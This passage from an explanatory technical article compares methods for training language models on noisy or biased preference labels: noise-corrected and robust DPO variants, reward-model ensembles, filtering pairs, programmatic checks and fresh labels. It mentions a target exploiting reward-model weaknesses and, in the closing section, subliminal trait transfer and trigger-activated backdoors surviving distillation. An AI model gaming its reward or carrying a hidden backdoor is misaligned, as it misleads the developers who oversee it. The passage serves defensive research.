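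| Loss | Random flips | Biased judge, short-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 1.00 | 0.24 |

Noise-corrected DPO removes the effect of the random flips but makes the systematic error worse, because it treats the correct minority of labels as noise. Conservative DPO mainly makes the target less certain and does not recover the true preference in either case.

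The correction adds almost no computation, but it needs more data. For a simplified model, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, $d$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Keeping the bound the same as with no flipped labels takes 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. The developer also has to know the flip rate or tune it on held-out data. If the estimate is too high, the loss can reward ever larger margins.

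Chowdhury and colleagues found their method more robust than DPO and conservative DPO on film reviews and on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. In a later test, *PLC-DPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets with randomly flipped labels. The noise-corrected model won only 44.4% and 40.2% of comparisons with plain DPO when 20% of labels were flipped, and 48.1% and 41.5% at 30%. The developers of a rival method ran this test and may not have tuned the noise-corrected one as carefully, but the results suggest that its guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to large models.

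Another method, Dr. DPO, protects against the worst plausible noise instead of assuming a particular flip rate. According to *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), it did worse than plain DPO once 20% or more of the labels were flipped in a way that depended on answer length. Robust training can also reduce performance when it isn't needed. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), the proposed variants did slightly worse than the baseline at 30% noise and better than plain DPO at 60%.

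### Using several reward models

A reward-model ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. The developer can use the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$r_{\mathrm{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k r_i,\qquad r_{\min}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\mathrm{pen}}=r_{\mathrm{mean}}-\lambda s,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $k$ scores and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the ensemble is.

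The choice matters most when errors are rare but large. In the earlier example, the reward model scores 99% of answers correctly and adds 10 points to the rest. The table shows how often the winner among 50 candidates received such a bonus when the developer adds a second, equally good reward model.

| Scoring | Overlap between the two models' errors | Chance that the winner has a large bonus |
|---|---|---|
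| One reward model | – | 39% |
| Mean of two | None beyond chance | 63% |
| Minimum of two | None beyond chance | 0.5% |
| Minimum of two | Half of the errors | 22% |
| Minimum of two | All of the errors | 39% |

The mean does worse than a single model here because the second model adds its own errors, and half of a 10-point bonus is still enough for an answer to win. The minimum works extremely well if the two models overrate different answers, but doesn't work at all if they overrate the same ones. Reward models often start from related language models and are trained on the same preference data, so shared errors are likely, as they were among the judges in Kohli's panel. If every model in an ensemble overrates long answers, their scores for those answers will be similar and the disagreement penalty will be small.

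Razin and colleagues suggest that using several reward models also makes it less likely that all of a target's usual answers get nearly the same score, but they did not test this. The computation grows with the number of reward models. Four of them would have to produce 12.8 million scores for WRPO's 3.2 million answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* needs less computation because it uses one model to predict both a score $\hat r$ and its uncertainty $\hat s$. The developer can then train on a cautious estimate such as $\hat r-1.28\,\hat s$, which the true reward should exceed nine times in ten if the uncertainty is normally distributed. But one model's estimate of its uncertainty may not account for biases found throughout its training data.

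### Leaving out doubtful pairs

A simpler remedy is to discard pairs whose labels look unreliable. According to *PORT* (2026), Filtered DPO scores both answers with a reward model and drops the pair if the gap is below a threshold.

Suppose the earlier scorer with bell-curve errors has a variance of 1 for both quality and error. A label then has a 54% chance of being right when the two scores differ by 0.2, 69% when they differ by 1 and 98% when they differ by 4. Dropping every pair whose scores differ by less than 1 removes 38% of the data and raises label accuracy from 75% to 85%.

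This filter doesn't work well when the reward model has a large bias. If the reward model adds 3 points for a source's style, it will often produce a wide gap between the scores of two equally good answers, and the filter will keep the pair. FuseChat-3.0's upper limit on the gap might remove some of these pairs, along with good ones.

Developers can also drop pairs on which judges disagree. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they agree on 52% of pairs and are right on 98.5% of those. Real judges do worse because they often share errors. Every judge must also read every pair, and the filter tends to discard difficult or unusual prompts, where the target may have the most to learn.

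A third option is to identify suspicious labels during training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes ROPO as learning a weight for each pair, which it can reduce to zero. In *PLC-DPO*'s tests, ROPO won about 69% of comparisons with plain DPO on both datasets when 30% of labels were randomly flipped. On clean labels, it won 50.3% on one dataset but only 25.9% on the other, so discarding pairs can do serious damage when the labels are correct. *PLC-DPO*'s own method estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie, and trains accordingly. It won about 70% with 30% of labels flipped and matched plain DPO on clean labels.

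*TUR-DPO* (2026) gives uncertain pairs less weight without removing them. On GSM8K mathematics problems, its win rate fell from 62.8% to 51.3% as the share of randomly flipped labels rose from zero to 30%, while plain DPO's fell from 58.7% to 42.1%. These experiments all flipped labels at random, so they do not show that the methods can handle a judge with a consistent bias.

### Programs and fresh labels

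When a program can check an answer, using one is usually better than correcting a reward model's mistakes afterwards. RewardBench 2 includes prompts with instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". A short program can check this perfectly, but the 21 top reward models and judges in the paper's main results picked the complying answer only 35% to 66% of the time. Such a check takes little compute to run. Most of the effort goes into writing it, or into writing the tests and reference solutions needed for code and mathematics. Many qualities of a good conversation have no such check.

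For everything else, the most direct remedy is to label the target's own answers. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained on the target's answers was more accurate on those answers than the one trained on UltraFeedback, but less accurate on UltraFeedback pairs. A developer who tested both reward models only on UltraFeedback would have chosen the wrong one for reinforcement learning with this target.

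For fusion, the reward model must also be accurate on the source answers, because training pushes the target towards some of them. The equal mixture may therefore suit fusion best, since it was almost as accurate as the specialised reward models on both kinds of answer.

The labels also go out of date, because the target's answers change as it learns. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes small updates to the reward model during training, using information from the target, and reports less exploitation of the reward model's weaknesses. But new labels from the same judge will still carry the judge's biases, so correcting those biases requires labels from a source that doesn't share them. People or programs can provide such labels. Paying people to label every round is expensive, so a developer might have them label only a few hundred of the target's answers and look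 for patterns in the mistakes.

### What a score on one answer cannot detect

These methods all check for bad answers or wrong labels, so they can miss a trait transmitted through many answers that each look fine. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that another model generated, even though the data have no visible connection to the trait. The effect is mainly a concern when the two models are closely related.

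Suppose a source model's trait makes it end 51% of its answers with an even number when 50% would be normal. No reward model could detect a problem in any one of these answers. Across 60,000 answers, the excess is about 600, or nearly five standard deviations, which is enough for a statistical test to detect and perhaps for a target model to learn from. Real patterns are harder to find because nobody knows in advance what to count.

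In Kim and Choi's experiments and in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, judgements alone carried such traits only weakly. Fusion with source-written answers exposes the target to much more of a source's text, but the sources usually differ from the target in size and family, which should reduce the risk. Developers can check for transferred traits by comparing how the target responds to questions unrelated to the training data before and after training, then repeating the training with a different source to see whether any change disappears. A backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, can also survive distillation while every answer to an ordinary prompt looks normal.
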